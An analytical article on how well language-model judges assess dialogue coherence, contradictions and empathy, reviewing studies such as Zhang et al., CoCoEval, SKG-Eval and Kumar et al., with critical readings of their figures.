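Here s₂ is the judge's score for the second utterance, given everything before it, and so on to the last utterance. An average dilutes rare failures. In a conversation of 21 utterances, 20 are scored. If the judge gives 19 of them a 5 and the other a 1, the average is 4.8, even if that one utterance made the rest of the conversation incoherent. The birthday conversation could get a perfect 5 unless the judge marked down the later replies for ignoring the original request.

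### High correlations, poor detection

Coherence looked like one of the easier qualities to assess in an early comparison of many judges. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested 30 language models on 12 datasets, six of single replies and six of whole conversations. They assessed relevance on the replies and coherence on the conversations. ChatGPT's coherence scores had a Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, of 0.72 with the reference labels. Its correlations were 0.71 for engagement, 0.57 for informativeness and 0.52 for diversity. The 28 open models had correlations from 0.08 to 0.66 for coherence.

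Only one of the six sets of conversations, FED-Dial, had human labels for coherence, and it contains 125 conversations. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the other five. On FED-Dial, ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the human labels, and GPT-4's had 0.76, its best result on any quality of whole conversations. These figures are respectable, but they may not measure coherence in particular. ChatGPT and PaLM 2, a Google model, had to give five ratings at once from a prompt that defined none of them. For PaLM 2 and one of the best open models, Tulu-13B, the scores for some pairs of qualities correlated above 0.90 on FED-Dial, so these models may have been giving much the same overall rating under several names.

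A more direct test is to damage a good conversation and see whether the coherence score falls. Zhang and colleagues did this in two ways, with 200 test cases for each. They shuffled the order of the utterances, or they replaced utterances with others. A judge passed a case if

score of the original − score of the damaged version > threshold

The threshold was 0.2 for shuffling and 0.1 for replacement. The researchers tried this only on the stronger models.

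| Judge | Correlation with coherence labels, all datasets | Shuffled conversations detected | Replaced utterances detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.72 | 53.5% | 73.0% |
| Tulu-13B | 0.66 | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.65 | 44.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 0.64 | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| Chimera-13B | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Baize-13B | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

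Shuffling is the purer test of coherence because it leaves every sentence as fluent as before and doesn't change the subject of the conversation. Even the best judge missed almost half of the shuffled conversations. Three judges with correlations of nearly 0.6 detected no damaged conversations of either kind, so their correlations did not come from sensitivity to the order in which people said things.

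The gap between ChatGPT and the open models may partly reflect their different scales. Unless the researchers rescaled ChatGPT's ratings, a drop of 0.2 is much larger on the open models' scale, a yes-or-no probability from 0 to 1, than on ChatGPT's scale of 1 to 5. Scale can't explain the whole gap, because LLaMA-2-Chat's engagement scores fell past the same threshold in 62% of cases when the researchers put generic remarks into a conversation.

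Vasselli and colleagues found a similar mismatch between correlation and detection for single replies. They generated up to 20 bad replies for each of 160 conversations and counted how often a judge scored a bad reply above the real human one. The most revealing bad replies repeated material from the conversation, usually the other speaker's last utterance, either alone or in front of the real reply. GPT-3.5 scored these above the real reply in 48% of cases on everyday conversations and 40% on conversations about supplied facts. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did so in only 6% and 2% of cases, respectively.

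GPT-3.5's error rate also depended on how its score was read. On the fact-based conversations, it fell from 40% to 9% when the researchers used a probability-weighted score, as G-Eval does, instead of the rating the model wrote. The model's correlation with human judgments of overall quality on the same data was practically unchanged (a Kendall's tau of 0.474 instead of 0.473), so correlation alone would not have shown the improvement.

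### Why old chatbots made the task look easy

Most of the datasets behind the early results contain replies from chatbots far weaker than current ones. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, give an example from Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates large language models. One speaker mentions chatting with clients online, the other asks what kind of service they provide, and Mitsuku replies, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this reply 5 out of 5 for fluency and 2 for relevance. It gave full marks for both to the replies that Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B wrote to the same question.

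A judge can do well on the old data without assessing coherence. FED-Dial contains 44 conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku, 40 with Google's chatbot Meena and 41 between humans. The weaker speakers were probably worse at most things, so a judge that noticed only irrelevant replies would still rank the conversations roughly correctly for coherence. This shortcut mostly fails with current chatbots, because nearly all their replies are fluent and relevant, and a judge has to read closely to find the remaining faults.

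Some of the drop in correlation on newer data would happen even with a good judge, because small random differences in scoring make up more of the total variation when all the conversations are of similar quality. But developers now have to choose between conversations of similar quality, so the lower figures are more relevant.

### Twelve incoherent conversations

To test judges on better material, Mendonça and colleagues took the first 100 test conversations from SODA, a collection written by GPT-3.5. The conversations average four turns, and none has more than eight. Three experts from the researchers' own laboratory marked each one as coherent or incoherent, and the majority decided. They found no fluency problems but judged 12 conversations incoherent. The study's definition of coherence also required a conversation to be free of contradictions, so some of the 12 may have been marked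 incoherent because they contained contradictions.

In one of these, a speaker wants to move back to their home country to be near family, and the other asks what will happen to the two of them. The first speaker replies that they won't be in different countries and will still live in the same region, but then suggests that the other could visit "in my home country". In the human annotation, the conversation is marked incoherent, with an overall score of 2 out of 5. GPT-4 called it coherent and gave it a 5.

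Given the same instructions as the annotators, GPT-4 flagged six conversations, two of which were among the 12. GPT-3.5 flagged one, which was also among the 12. The F1+ was 0.22 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for GPT-3.5.

The two models rank in the opposite order by correlation with the human labels. GPT-3.5 reached 0.27, tying with Llama 3 70B for the highest coherence correlation in the study, while GPT-4 reached only 0.17. But 0.27 is exactly the correlation that results from flagging one incoherent conversation and nothing else, so GPT-3.5 missed 11 of the 12. GPT-4 found two, but its four false alarms lowered its correlation.

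Twelve positive cases are too few to establish much more than this. A judge that flagged one conversation at random would have a 12% chance of matching GPT-3.5's result, and one that flagged six at random would find at least two of the 12 about 15% of the time. The data therefore don't clearly show that either model did better than guessing. GPT-4 may also be better than its result suggests, since its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The human labels are also open to dispute. Each expert's coherence marks correlated at only about 0.70 with the average of all three experts' marks, even though that average includes the expert's own.

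Other prompts did not help much. The researchers also tried G-Eval, averaging 20 sampled scores, and LLM-Eval, which uses a scale up to 100. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, the coherence correlations were 0.17 to 0.25. LLM-Eval's developers had reported a correlation of 0.71 for overall quality on the FED conversations, but on SODA, with GPT-4, it was only 0.38. GPT-4 had a lower coherence correlation than GPT-3.5 with two of the three prompts, which contradicts Mendonça and colleagues' conclusion that larger models were consistently better on coherence.

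GPT-4 did better on common sense, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.43. The researchers' explanation is that a judge can usually spot an illogical action where it occurs, but has to compare different parts of the conversation to spot incoherence. This seems plausible and fits the human labels, in which longer conversations were somewhat more likely to be incoherent (a correlation of −0.23 between length and coherence), while common-sense faults were unrelated to length. However, the sample contained few long conversations.

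GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations, which may also matter because a judge could overlook the kinds of mistakes that it or a related model tends to make. The larger six-language test that Mendonça and colleagues published a year later reduces this problem by using a variety of newer chatbots.

Models sometimes do much better on other recent conversations. *ToolFlow* (2024) generates conversations about using software tools. Four doctoral students rated 50 of them, and GPT-4's coherence ratings correlated with theirs at 0.76. These conversations have a task to complete, which probably makes it clearer what should come next. But a task doesn't guarantee good agreement. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, the judge and humans agreed noticeably less on coherence than on naturalness.

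### Group conversations and assistant-like style

A stronger model doesn't necessarily agree with people about what makes a good conversation. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, in *Style over Substance*, tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations among several people. The judges agreed with humans at a kappa of only about 0.11 to 0.17. The researchers presented this as a negative result in April 2026 at *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, an ICLR workshop on the weaknesses of language models.

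Group conversation is harder to follow than an exchange between two speakers. A remark may answer something a third person said several messages earlier, each participant has a distinct personality, and often nobody is trying to get anything done. Samanta and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that change one element at a time) and stress tests to find out why the judges disagreed with people. The judges could detect extreme topic drift, but they preferred utterances that sounded like an AI assistant to natural dialogue. For example, when friends are deciding where to eat, someone might write "not Thai again". An assistant-like version would acknowledge everyone's suggestions and offer a balanced way to choose, which is more polite and complete, but very few people talk to their friends that way. The researchers conclude that the judges were classifying style instead of evaluating the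 conversation.

Earlier work on single answers found a similar preference. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges rate answers on five criteria and overall. Across the models tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score for a panel of four judges. Changing one important fact in each of the top-scoring model's answers lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. These tests didn't measure coherence, but they show how heavily a judge can weigh tone even when its instructions list correctness as a separate criterion. Friends in a group chat are often sarcastic, so a judge like this would probably give their normal conversation a low score.

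The low kappas don't clearly show a failure to judge coherence. People who compare contributions to a group conversation may care about humour, character or whether someone sounds real, as well as whether a remark follows from what came before. If both contributions are coherent, a judge that prefers the more assistant-like one disagrees with people about style rather than coherence. Disagreement over preferences alone can't support Samanta and colleagues' claim that the judges are blind to "interactional coherence". The judges' success with extreme topic drift doesn't show that they can judge coherence either, because a sudden change of subject is mainly a failure of relevance. In 2023, ChatGPT similarly detected replaced utterances more often than shuffled ones.

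The size of the disagreement is also hard to interpret without the kappa between humans on the same task. Judges can probably evaluate some group conversations, since the judge in *MultiTalk* ranked multi-party conversations much as people did on general measures of quality.

The kind of label seems to matter at least as much as the model. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations whose tone changes over time, Gemini 3 Flash used the human annotators' guidelines to mark whether the tone had drifted and in which direction. It agreed with the human majority at kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. These figures are not directly comparable with Samanta's, because tone is easier to recognize than coherence and the reference was a majority verdict. But they show that a Gemini model of the same generation can follow changes across a conversation when its instructions define what to look for.

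A test that held style constant would separate the two explanations. Researchers could take natural group conversations, move one remark to a place where it no longer makes sense, and ask people and judges which version is better. If the judges chose the original as reliably as people did, their low agreement in the earlier task would come from differences over style. Samanta and colleagues' warning against training dialogue systems on these judges would hold either way, because the training could reward an assistant-like style instead of coherence.

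## Detecting contradictions

In the ABC-Eval conversations, most of GPT-3.5's self-contradiction flags were false alarms, and even the two sets of human labels often disagreed. This may be surprising, because contradiction seems to depend less on taste than coherence does. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true.

One difficulty is that the word covers several different faults:

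| Type | What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a reply | Two parts of the same reply | Asked if it has children, a chatbot says no, it only has a daughter |
| Self-contradiction across turns | A reply and the speaker's own earlier statement | A chatbot says it is in Beijing, then that it is in Shanghai |
| Partner contradiction | A reply and the other speaker's statement | A user mentions being vegetarian, and the chatbot later recalls their love of steak |
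| Role confusion | A reply and the speaker's place in the conversation | A chatbot asks the user's school year, then answers its own question as if it were the user |
| External contradiction | A reply and a record outside the conversation | A booking assistant offers three Spanish restaurants when its database lists two |

The daughter, Beijing and school-year examples come from *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of Chinese chatbot conversations. Researchers categorize contradictions differently. Finch and colleagues gave partner contradiction its own label, while Zheng and colleagues count a conflict with either speaker's earlier words as a "history contradiction". Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

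### Five steps and two bookings

Whether the detector is a person, a language model or an ordinary program, it has to do five things:

1. Extract the commitments, meaning the claims that a speaker has put forward as true. Questions and jokes usually contain none.
2. Attribute each commitment to the right speaker.
3. Match references across turns, so that "the boat" and "the 9:40 ferry" count as the same thing.
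4. Decide whether both commitments can be true.
5. Allow for honest corrections and changed circumstances.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to book ferry tickets for four people, and it replies that it has booked four seats on the 9:40. He asks if he can bring a dog. The chatbot says that dogs are welcome and that his six seats are on the upper deck. The chatbot has contradicted itself, because the same booking can't be for both four seats and six, and nothing said in between explains the change.

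Now suppose that instead of asking about a dog, the man says his sister and her daughter are coming too. The chatbot says there is room for them and that his six seats are on the upper deck. The number again changes from four to six, but this time the change is a legitimate update. The man never says "six" or asks for a change, so the detector has to infer that two more people are joining a party of four.

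A third possibility is that the chatbot corrects itself, saying that it booked six seats and was wrong to say four. The two claims still conflict, but the chatbot has withdrawn the first. A judge of factual accuracy should count the first claim as an error, but a contradiction detector that penalized the correction would favour chatbots that don't correct their mistakes.

A failure at any step can lead to a wrong judgment. GPT-3.5, for example, failed at the second step when it attributed the user's remark about the pandemic to the chatbot, so it reported a contradiction that did not exist.

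### Early datasets

Before LLM judges were common, researchers trained smaller models to detect contradictions, using datasets that are now mainly of historical interest. An early one, DECODE, released by Yixin Nie and colleagues in 2021, contains English conversations whose last utterance contradicts something earlier. According to Zheng and colleagues, people wrote most of these contradictions on purpose, so they may not resemble the ones chatbots make.

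Zheng and colleagues wanted their dataset, CDConv, to contain contradictions that chatbots had produced themselves. They first read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO, and found only about one contradiction per conversation of roughly 30 turns. To get more, they asked the chatbots automatically generated questions. The most effective method was to ask whether the chatbot knew something that the user had just told it. EVA contradicted the earlier conversation in 62% of its replies to such questions, and PLATO in 43%. The dataset has 11,660 conversations, each with two messages from the user and two from the chatbot.

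Many of these contradictions can't be detected without reading the user's messages. In one conversation, the user asks which animals the chatbot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it says it dislikes cats but likes all the others. Without the first question, a reader can't tell that "Dogs, cats" means the chatbot likes cats. The user's messages can also show that an apparent contradiction isn't one. A chatbot that says it loves rice and then says "I dislike!" seems to contradict itself if the reader can't see that the second question was about noodles.

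RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, was slightly more accurate when it saw more of the conversation. It was right 75.7% of the time when it saw only the chatbot's two messages, and 78.6% when it saw all four. Checking for each type of contradiction separately, with only the messages relevant to that type, raised this to 80.4%. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 63% of the time. Even the best version of RoBERTa had an F1 of only 33 for contradictions within a reply, compared with 71 for history contradictions. It also struggled when spotting the conflict required arithmetic. In one conversation it got wrong, a chatbot said it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m.

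Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, built a dataset of 12,387 short dialogues, about half of them contradictory, and tested larger models on 2,728 of them. Without training on the task, Llama 3 8B flagged 96.1% of the contradictory dialogues. But its accuracy was 49.9%, so it must also have flagged more than 80% of the dialogues without contradictions. Training raised its accuracy to 96.9%.

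That improvement may have little to do with detecting contradictions. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the others came from two older collections that Wen and colleagues assumed were free of contradictions. A model could therefore do very well by learning to recognize ChatGPT's style. Testing the trained models on ChatGPT dialogues without contradictions would have shown whether they relied on style.

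### Six contradictions in 1,080 turns

A more recent test uses longer and more natural conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* introduces CoCoEval, a framework for comparing simulated conversations with human ones. It uses 30-turn excerpts from business, academic and government meetings and from debates, along with continuations by GPT-4.1. The researchers needed a judge to count misunderstandings, interruptions and contradictions so they could test whether the simulations contain as many as the human conversations do.

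Five doctoral students checked the judge. They followed the same instructions as the model and did not know which conversations were simulated. They rated the overall consistency of 54 conversations from 1 to 10, and marked ten behaviours in the 1,080 turns of 36 conversations. One behaviour, "logical contradiction", covers conflicts with the speaker's own earlier statements or with background information about the speaker. Conflicts with what other people said mostly fall under "misunderstanding".

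The researchers measured agreement between humans by correlating each annotator's scores with the average of the other four. For contradictions, each score was the number of contradictory turns in a conversation.

| Rater | Agreement with humans on overall consistency | Agreement with humans on number of contradictions | Contradictory turns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.521 | 0.211 | 6.0 on average |
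| o4-mini | 0.546 | 0.044 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.284 | 0.286 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 High | 0.240 | 0.286 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.223 | 0.106 | 6 |

OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the annotators on overall consistency about as well as they agreed with each other, but this does not show that it can find contradictions. The definition of consistency also includes factual accuracy and the avoidance of repetition, and the 54 conversations came from very different sources. Across the full benchmark, o4-mini gave human continuations an average consistency score of 5.2, compared with 9.5 for continuations in which GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once. A judge's scores could correlate well with the annotators' largely because it can distinguish untidy real meetings from tidy simulated ones.

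o4-mini's near-zero correlation in detecting contradictions could easily be due to chance, because the conversations contained so few of them. Suppose one rater finds a contradiction in 6 of the 36 conversations and another finds one in 4. Their correlation is 0.08 if they flagged one conversation in common and 0.32 if they flagged two. That one extra conversation changes the correlation by more than the gap between o4-mini's 0.044 and the humans' 0.211.

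The human annotations are also a weak reference. The correlation of 0.211 between annotators is not significantly above zero, so they may have been marking largely different turns. A model that disagrees with them could be missing contradictions or finding ones that the annotators overlooked, as people easily do in a long meeting. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.286 was significantly above zero and slightly higher than the humans', but the model flagged at least twice as many turns as the average annotator. No one can tell how many of the extra flags were false alarms without checking them.

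The table suggests that a judge's performance on overall consistency is a poor guide to its performance on contradictions. The model that agreed most with people on overall consistency agreed least with them on contradictions. CoCoEval uses o4-mini as its judge and argues that the model's weakness on contradictions matters little because they are rare in these meetings. This is reasonable for comparing a wide range of behaviours, which was the paper's purpose, but not for counting contradictions.

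Judges may also mistake legitimate updates for contradictions. The study's example of a contradiction is a participant who says that a remote control runs on one AA battery and later says that it needs two. If the meeting is about designing the remote control, the team could have changed the design in between, and the one-line definition makes no exception for this. When o4-mini judged the full benchmark, it found 0.64 contradictions per 30 turns in product meetings and no more than 0.12 in any other kind of conversation. Designers may contradict themselves more often, or they may change their minds more often and o4-mini may count those changes as contradictions.

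### Success on explicit logic

Models can do far better when someone else has already carried out the early steps. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of statements about the positions of imaginary objects, such as "one object is five units east and two units north of another". The list had as many statements as objects, one more than needed to fix every position, and the statements conflicted. In a simpler example, B is three units east of A, C is four units east of B, and A is five units east of C. These moves add up to 12 units east, which is impossible because a trip from A back to A should end where it began.

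The models had to say where one object lay relative to another, or answer that the information was inconsistent. These are the shares of 380 questions in which they recognized the inconsistency:

| Model | Contradiction recognized |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 91.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.16% |
| GPT-4o | 15.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.47% |

Every question involved a contradiction, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The table therefore gives sensitivity but no false-alarm rate. A related experiment makes it unlikely that o4-mini was flagging everything. When the statements were consistent and the models only had to work out positions, o4-mini's error score was 0% for east–west and about 3% for north–south. GPT-4o's error score was above 72% for both, so it may have missed the contradictions because it could not follow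 the chain of positions. It might do better when a conflict takes less calculation to see.

The 380 questions may also all be about a single contradictory list, since the maps in the study have 20 objects, and 20 objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs. If so, o4-mini's near-perfect score shows that it can reliably spot one contradiction, however it is asked.

Success on this test probably doesn't carry over to conversation. The statements in Lin and colleagues' test are explicit and always name each object the same way. They come from a single source, nobody changes their mind, and the prompt warns the model that the information may conflict. The model only has to do the fourth step, deciding whether the statements can all be true together. In a meeting, a judge first has to find the two relevant remarks among dozens of others and establish that they are about the same thing.

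The contrast between o4-mini's 98.95% here and its 0.044 in the meetings fits this explanation, but it is not strong evidence because we can conclude little from the second figure. Stronger evidence would require testing the same contradictions both in their original conversation and as a bare list of claims. An experiment on restaurant bookings, described below, comes close to this.

### A graph of statements

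If the logic is the easy part, one remedy is to record who has claimed what and check each new claim against that record. *SKG-Eval* does this with a graph. A language model breaks each turn into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (booking, has seats, four). The subjects and objects become points in the graph, and the relations link them. The model also labels each triple, as fact or advice, for instance, and as "exclusive" if only one value can hold at a time.

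A program then matches references. It converts words and phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them. If a new subject is at least 0.80 similar to an existing one, on a scale where 1 means identical, the program treats them as the same thing. It then compares each new claim with the older claims about the same subject, using a series of rules. The first rule that applies determines the program's confidence that there is a contradiction:

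| Rule | Applies when | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one of the two relations contains a word such as "not", and the objects are similar | 0.95 |
| Antonyms | The relations are listed opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
| Numbers | The relations are similar and the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Exclusive values | The relations are nearly identical, the objects differ, and only one value can hold | 0.60 or more |
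| Drift | The relations are similar and the objects are related but different | 0.45 to 0.90 |

The logic score for a turn is

logic score = 1 − highest confidence found

In the first ferry conversation, the number rule should apply, giving a logic score of 0.08. The program combines this with scores for relevance and for connection to the earlier conversation. If those were 0.8 and 1.0, the usual weights would give

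0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.624

This result is just above the pass mark of 0.60, even though the chatbot has contradicted itself. To prevent such a pass, the program caps the result at 0.40 whenever the logic score is below 0.60.

The second ferry conversation shows the weakness of the method. SKG-Eval's filter for legitimate updates removes outdated claims before the comparison, but it looks for words such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" or "instead" in the user's message. The man who mentions his sister and her daughter uses none of them, so the chatbot's correct reply would probably fail just as its error did. The filter also doesn't cover a chatbot that corrects its own mistake, because it only checks the user's messages.

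The rules could also produce false alarms when nothing has changed. As published, the number rule does not require the two numbers to measure the same thing, so "the hotel has 3 lifts" and "the hotel has 40 rooms" could count as a contradiction. The paper mentions an additional check for exclusive values that might prevent this, but does not include it in the list of rules. Even the weakest rule triggers the cap, because its minimum confidence of 0.45 gives a logic score of 0.55. Yet in one of the paper's worked examples, a turn with a score of 0.55 passes.

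On conversations built to test the rules, SKG-Eval had a reported mean F1 of 79.8, compared with 60.4 for GPT-4o reading the whole conversation and 47.8 for GPT-4o reading only the latest exchange. For changed numbers, the scores were 71, 47 and 34. Without the number rule, SKG-Eval's score on these fell to 49, so the rule accounts for nearly all of its lead over GPT-4o reading the whole conversation.

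But the comparison favours SKG-Eval in several ways. The researchers designed six test sessions, each aimed at a particular part of their own system. GPT-4o had to rate the general quality of a reply from 1 to 5, and might have found more contradictions if the prompt had asked only about those. In one session, a judge would also lose marks for not treating "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor" as a conflict, although the same person can easily do both.

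The paper reports only F1 for these tests, not a separate false-alarm rate. It also reports no result for the sixth session, in which a user changes a main dish from tacos to salmon and the system should flag nothing. That result would have been the most useful for judging whether the system can tell an error from an update.

SKG-Eval also agreed better with human ratings of whole conversations. On MultiChallenge, a collection of longer and more difficult conversations, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.74, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o with the full history. Replacing SKG-Eval's rules with a conventional contradiction classifier reduced its correlation to 0.65. These ratings cover overall quality, so they are only indirect evidence about contradictions. In another comparison, a ranking of six chatbots, the paper reports a Kendall's tau of 0.73 between the LLM judge and humans,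 but the value calculated from its printed scores is 0.33. This error makes the LLM judge look better, not SKG-Eval, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the paper's other figures.

The motivation for the system is also weaker than it appears, because *SKG-Eval* cites Ebubechukwu and colleagues for the claim that LLM judges are poor at finding contradictions, but their results for GPT-4o do not establish this.

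### Constraint solving for bookings

Contradictions are easier to define when a conversation has a task and a database behind it. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats such a task-oriented dialogue (TOD) like a sudoku. Each mention of a cuisine, area, price or number of results is a cell with a limited set of possible values. A program called a constraint solver looks for ways to fill in all the cells without breaking any rules.

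The rules follow six patterns:

- A value must be of the right kind, so an area cannot fill the place of a cuisine.
- Mentions of the same thing must have the same value.
- Alternatives listed together must differ.
- If the assistant says there are no matches, the database must contain none.
- If it says there are some, the database must contain at least one.
- If it gives a number, the database must contain exactly that many.

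In the paper's example, the database has a cheap Spanish restaurant, a moderately priced Spanish one and a cheap Lebanese one. A user asks for Spanish food, and the assistant says that three restaurants serve it. The user asks for a cheap one, and the assistant offers Beirut, the Lebanese restaurant. The solver compares the conversation with the closest valid solution and finds that "three" should be "two", "Lebanese" should be "Spanish", and "Beirut" should be "Taberna". These corrections would help a developer much more than a judge's score of 2 out of 5, because they show what is wrong and how to fix it.

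Labruna and colleagues tested this on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of booking dialogues. Half were consistent, and they had introduced errors into the other half by randomly changing values.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Solver, with GPT-4o identifying the values | 75.9% |
| Solver, with the dataset's own annotations, checking each turn separately | 79.0% |
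| Solver, with the dataset's own annotations, checking the whole conversation | 91.6% |

The only baseline is random guessing. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o or any other model to judge the conversations directly, so the experiment cannot show whether the solver is better than an LLM judge. They also report no false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 75.9% means 26 wrong answers, which could be false alarms or missed contradictions, so the system could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to nearly half of the 54 consistent conversations.

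Even the 91.6% may be somewhat too high. The researchers used the solver and manual inspection to find and remove original conversations that were already inconsistent, about 10% of the total. This probably removed some conversations that the solver would have wrongly flagged. Random changes to values may also be easier to catch than the mistakes a real assistant makes. None of the six patterns explicitly covers a user who asks for Spanish food and then decides on Italian.

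The solver uses the same logic in every row of the table, so the differences in accuracy come from the information it receives. With reliable annotations for the whole conversation, it was right about 99 times out of 108. When GPT-4o had to extract the values, it was right 82 times. Checking each turn separately lowered accuracy almost as much, because suggesting a Lebanese restaurant is an error only in light of the earlier request for Spanish food.

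Extraction is also the main practical problem for *SKG-Eval*, which reports that its system failed most often because the language model broke a claim into incomplete pieces or did not recognize that two names meant the same thing. If the model never records that the ferry booking was for four, no rule can detect that six is wrong. Keeping a record makes such a mistake easier to find, since a person can read the list of claims and see that one is missing, but it does not make the mistake less likely. The program will also give the same wrong verdict every time it runs on that record.

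## Judging empathy

A judge that scores a reply for empathy could be assessing its wording, the impression it makes on an outside reader, or whether the person who received it felt understood. A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who told a chatbot they were worried about making progress on several projects. The chatbot answered with seven suggestions, and the user said this was overwhelming. The chatbot then apologized and offered three more. The apology was worded empathically, and an outside reader might well give credit for it, but the user rated the reply "Poor", called its empathy "superficial" and said that they would have felt invalidated if a person had talked to them like this.

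Judging empathy doesn't require knowing whether a chatbot can feel anything. Kumar and colleagues set that question aside and study empathic communication, which they define as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives in order to make them feel understood. A transcript shows the acknowledgment and response, but often doesn't show whether the person felt understood.

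### What the questions ask

Kumar and colleagues used four sets of questions, one of which, Lend an Ear, they introduced themselves.

| Framework | Scale | What the rater assesses | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | 3 points | What the reply expresses | Emotional Reactions (warmth or concern), Explorations (attempts to explore the person's experiences), Interpretations (communicating an understanding of them) |
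| Perceived Empathy | 7 points | Mostly how the reply would make the recipient feel | Understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for, seen; also emotional support, practical advice and effort |
| Lend an Ear | 5 points | What the supporter did, good and bad | Validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, paraphrasing to show understanding; also unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions |
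| Empathetic Dialogues | 5 points | Overall quality | Empathy, relevance, fluency |

Suppose someone writes that their manager criticized them in front of the whole team, and gets this reply: "That's awful, I'm so sorry. My old boss did that to me for years. You should look for another job." On EPITOME, the reply would score well for Emotional Reactions and get nothing for Explorations, since it asks no questions. On Lend an Ear, it would lose marks for turning to the supporter's own story and giving unrequested advice. On Perceived Empathy, the rater has to guess how the person would feel, because some people would feel less alone after reading the reply and others would feel brushed aside.

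The Perceived Empathy questions mention the recipient's feelings, but an outsider's answers to them are still an outsider's impression. For eight of the nine questions, more than 90% of the variation in the experts' answers was predictable from their answers to the others, so six separate scores for "understood", "validated" and so on may all measure much the same thing. The Lend an Ear questions mostly describe different acts, so a developer can see from a low score what to change.

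### Near-expert agreement

The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had experts rate 200 conversations, 50 for each framework. People wrote all the supportive replies. For three frameworks, the researchers chose conversations with a range of earlier crowdworker scores to include both good and poor support. The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar, all co-authors. Each gave 1,050 ratings, working from a short overview and the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions, with a prompt that explained empathic communication and gave three example conversations with expert scores. The three models agreed with each other fairly well (a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60), so the main results use only Gemini.

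The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. Gemini reached 0.58 or more on 15 of the 21 questions. Crowdworkers had a median of 0.33 and reached that level on only one. These are some of the results:

| Question | Framework | Between experts (median) | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
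| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
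| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Agreement was highest for visible acts, such as giving advice or asking a question that invites someone to say more. For Interpretations, raters have to decide whether a reply communicates an understanding of someone's feelings, and the experts' median kappa was only 0.29. One pair of experts had a kappa of 0.62, while the other two pairs had 0.26 and 0.29, so one expert probably read the question differently. When two of three raters agree, the median rating tends to match theirs, which may be why Gemini reached 0.59 even though the experts seem to have been divided.

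Crowdworkers were more generous than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but another marked it as validating emotions, a third as encouraging elaboration and a fourth as demonstrating understanding. Gemini was usually closer to the experts than crowdworkers were, but on whether replies were relevant, crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.56 with the experts and Gemini had 0.23.

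Each kappa is calculated from only 50 conversations, so small differences between questions mean little. The junior scholar had trained with one of the professors, which could have raised the experts' agreement. But Kumar and colleagues point out that experts would probably agree more if they first practised with a shared coding guide.

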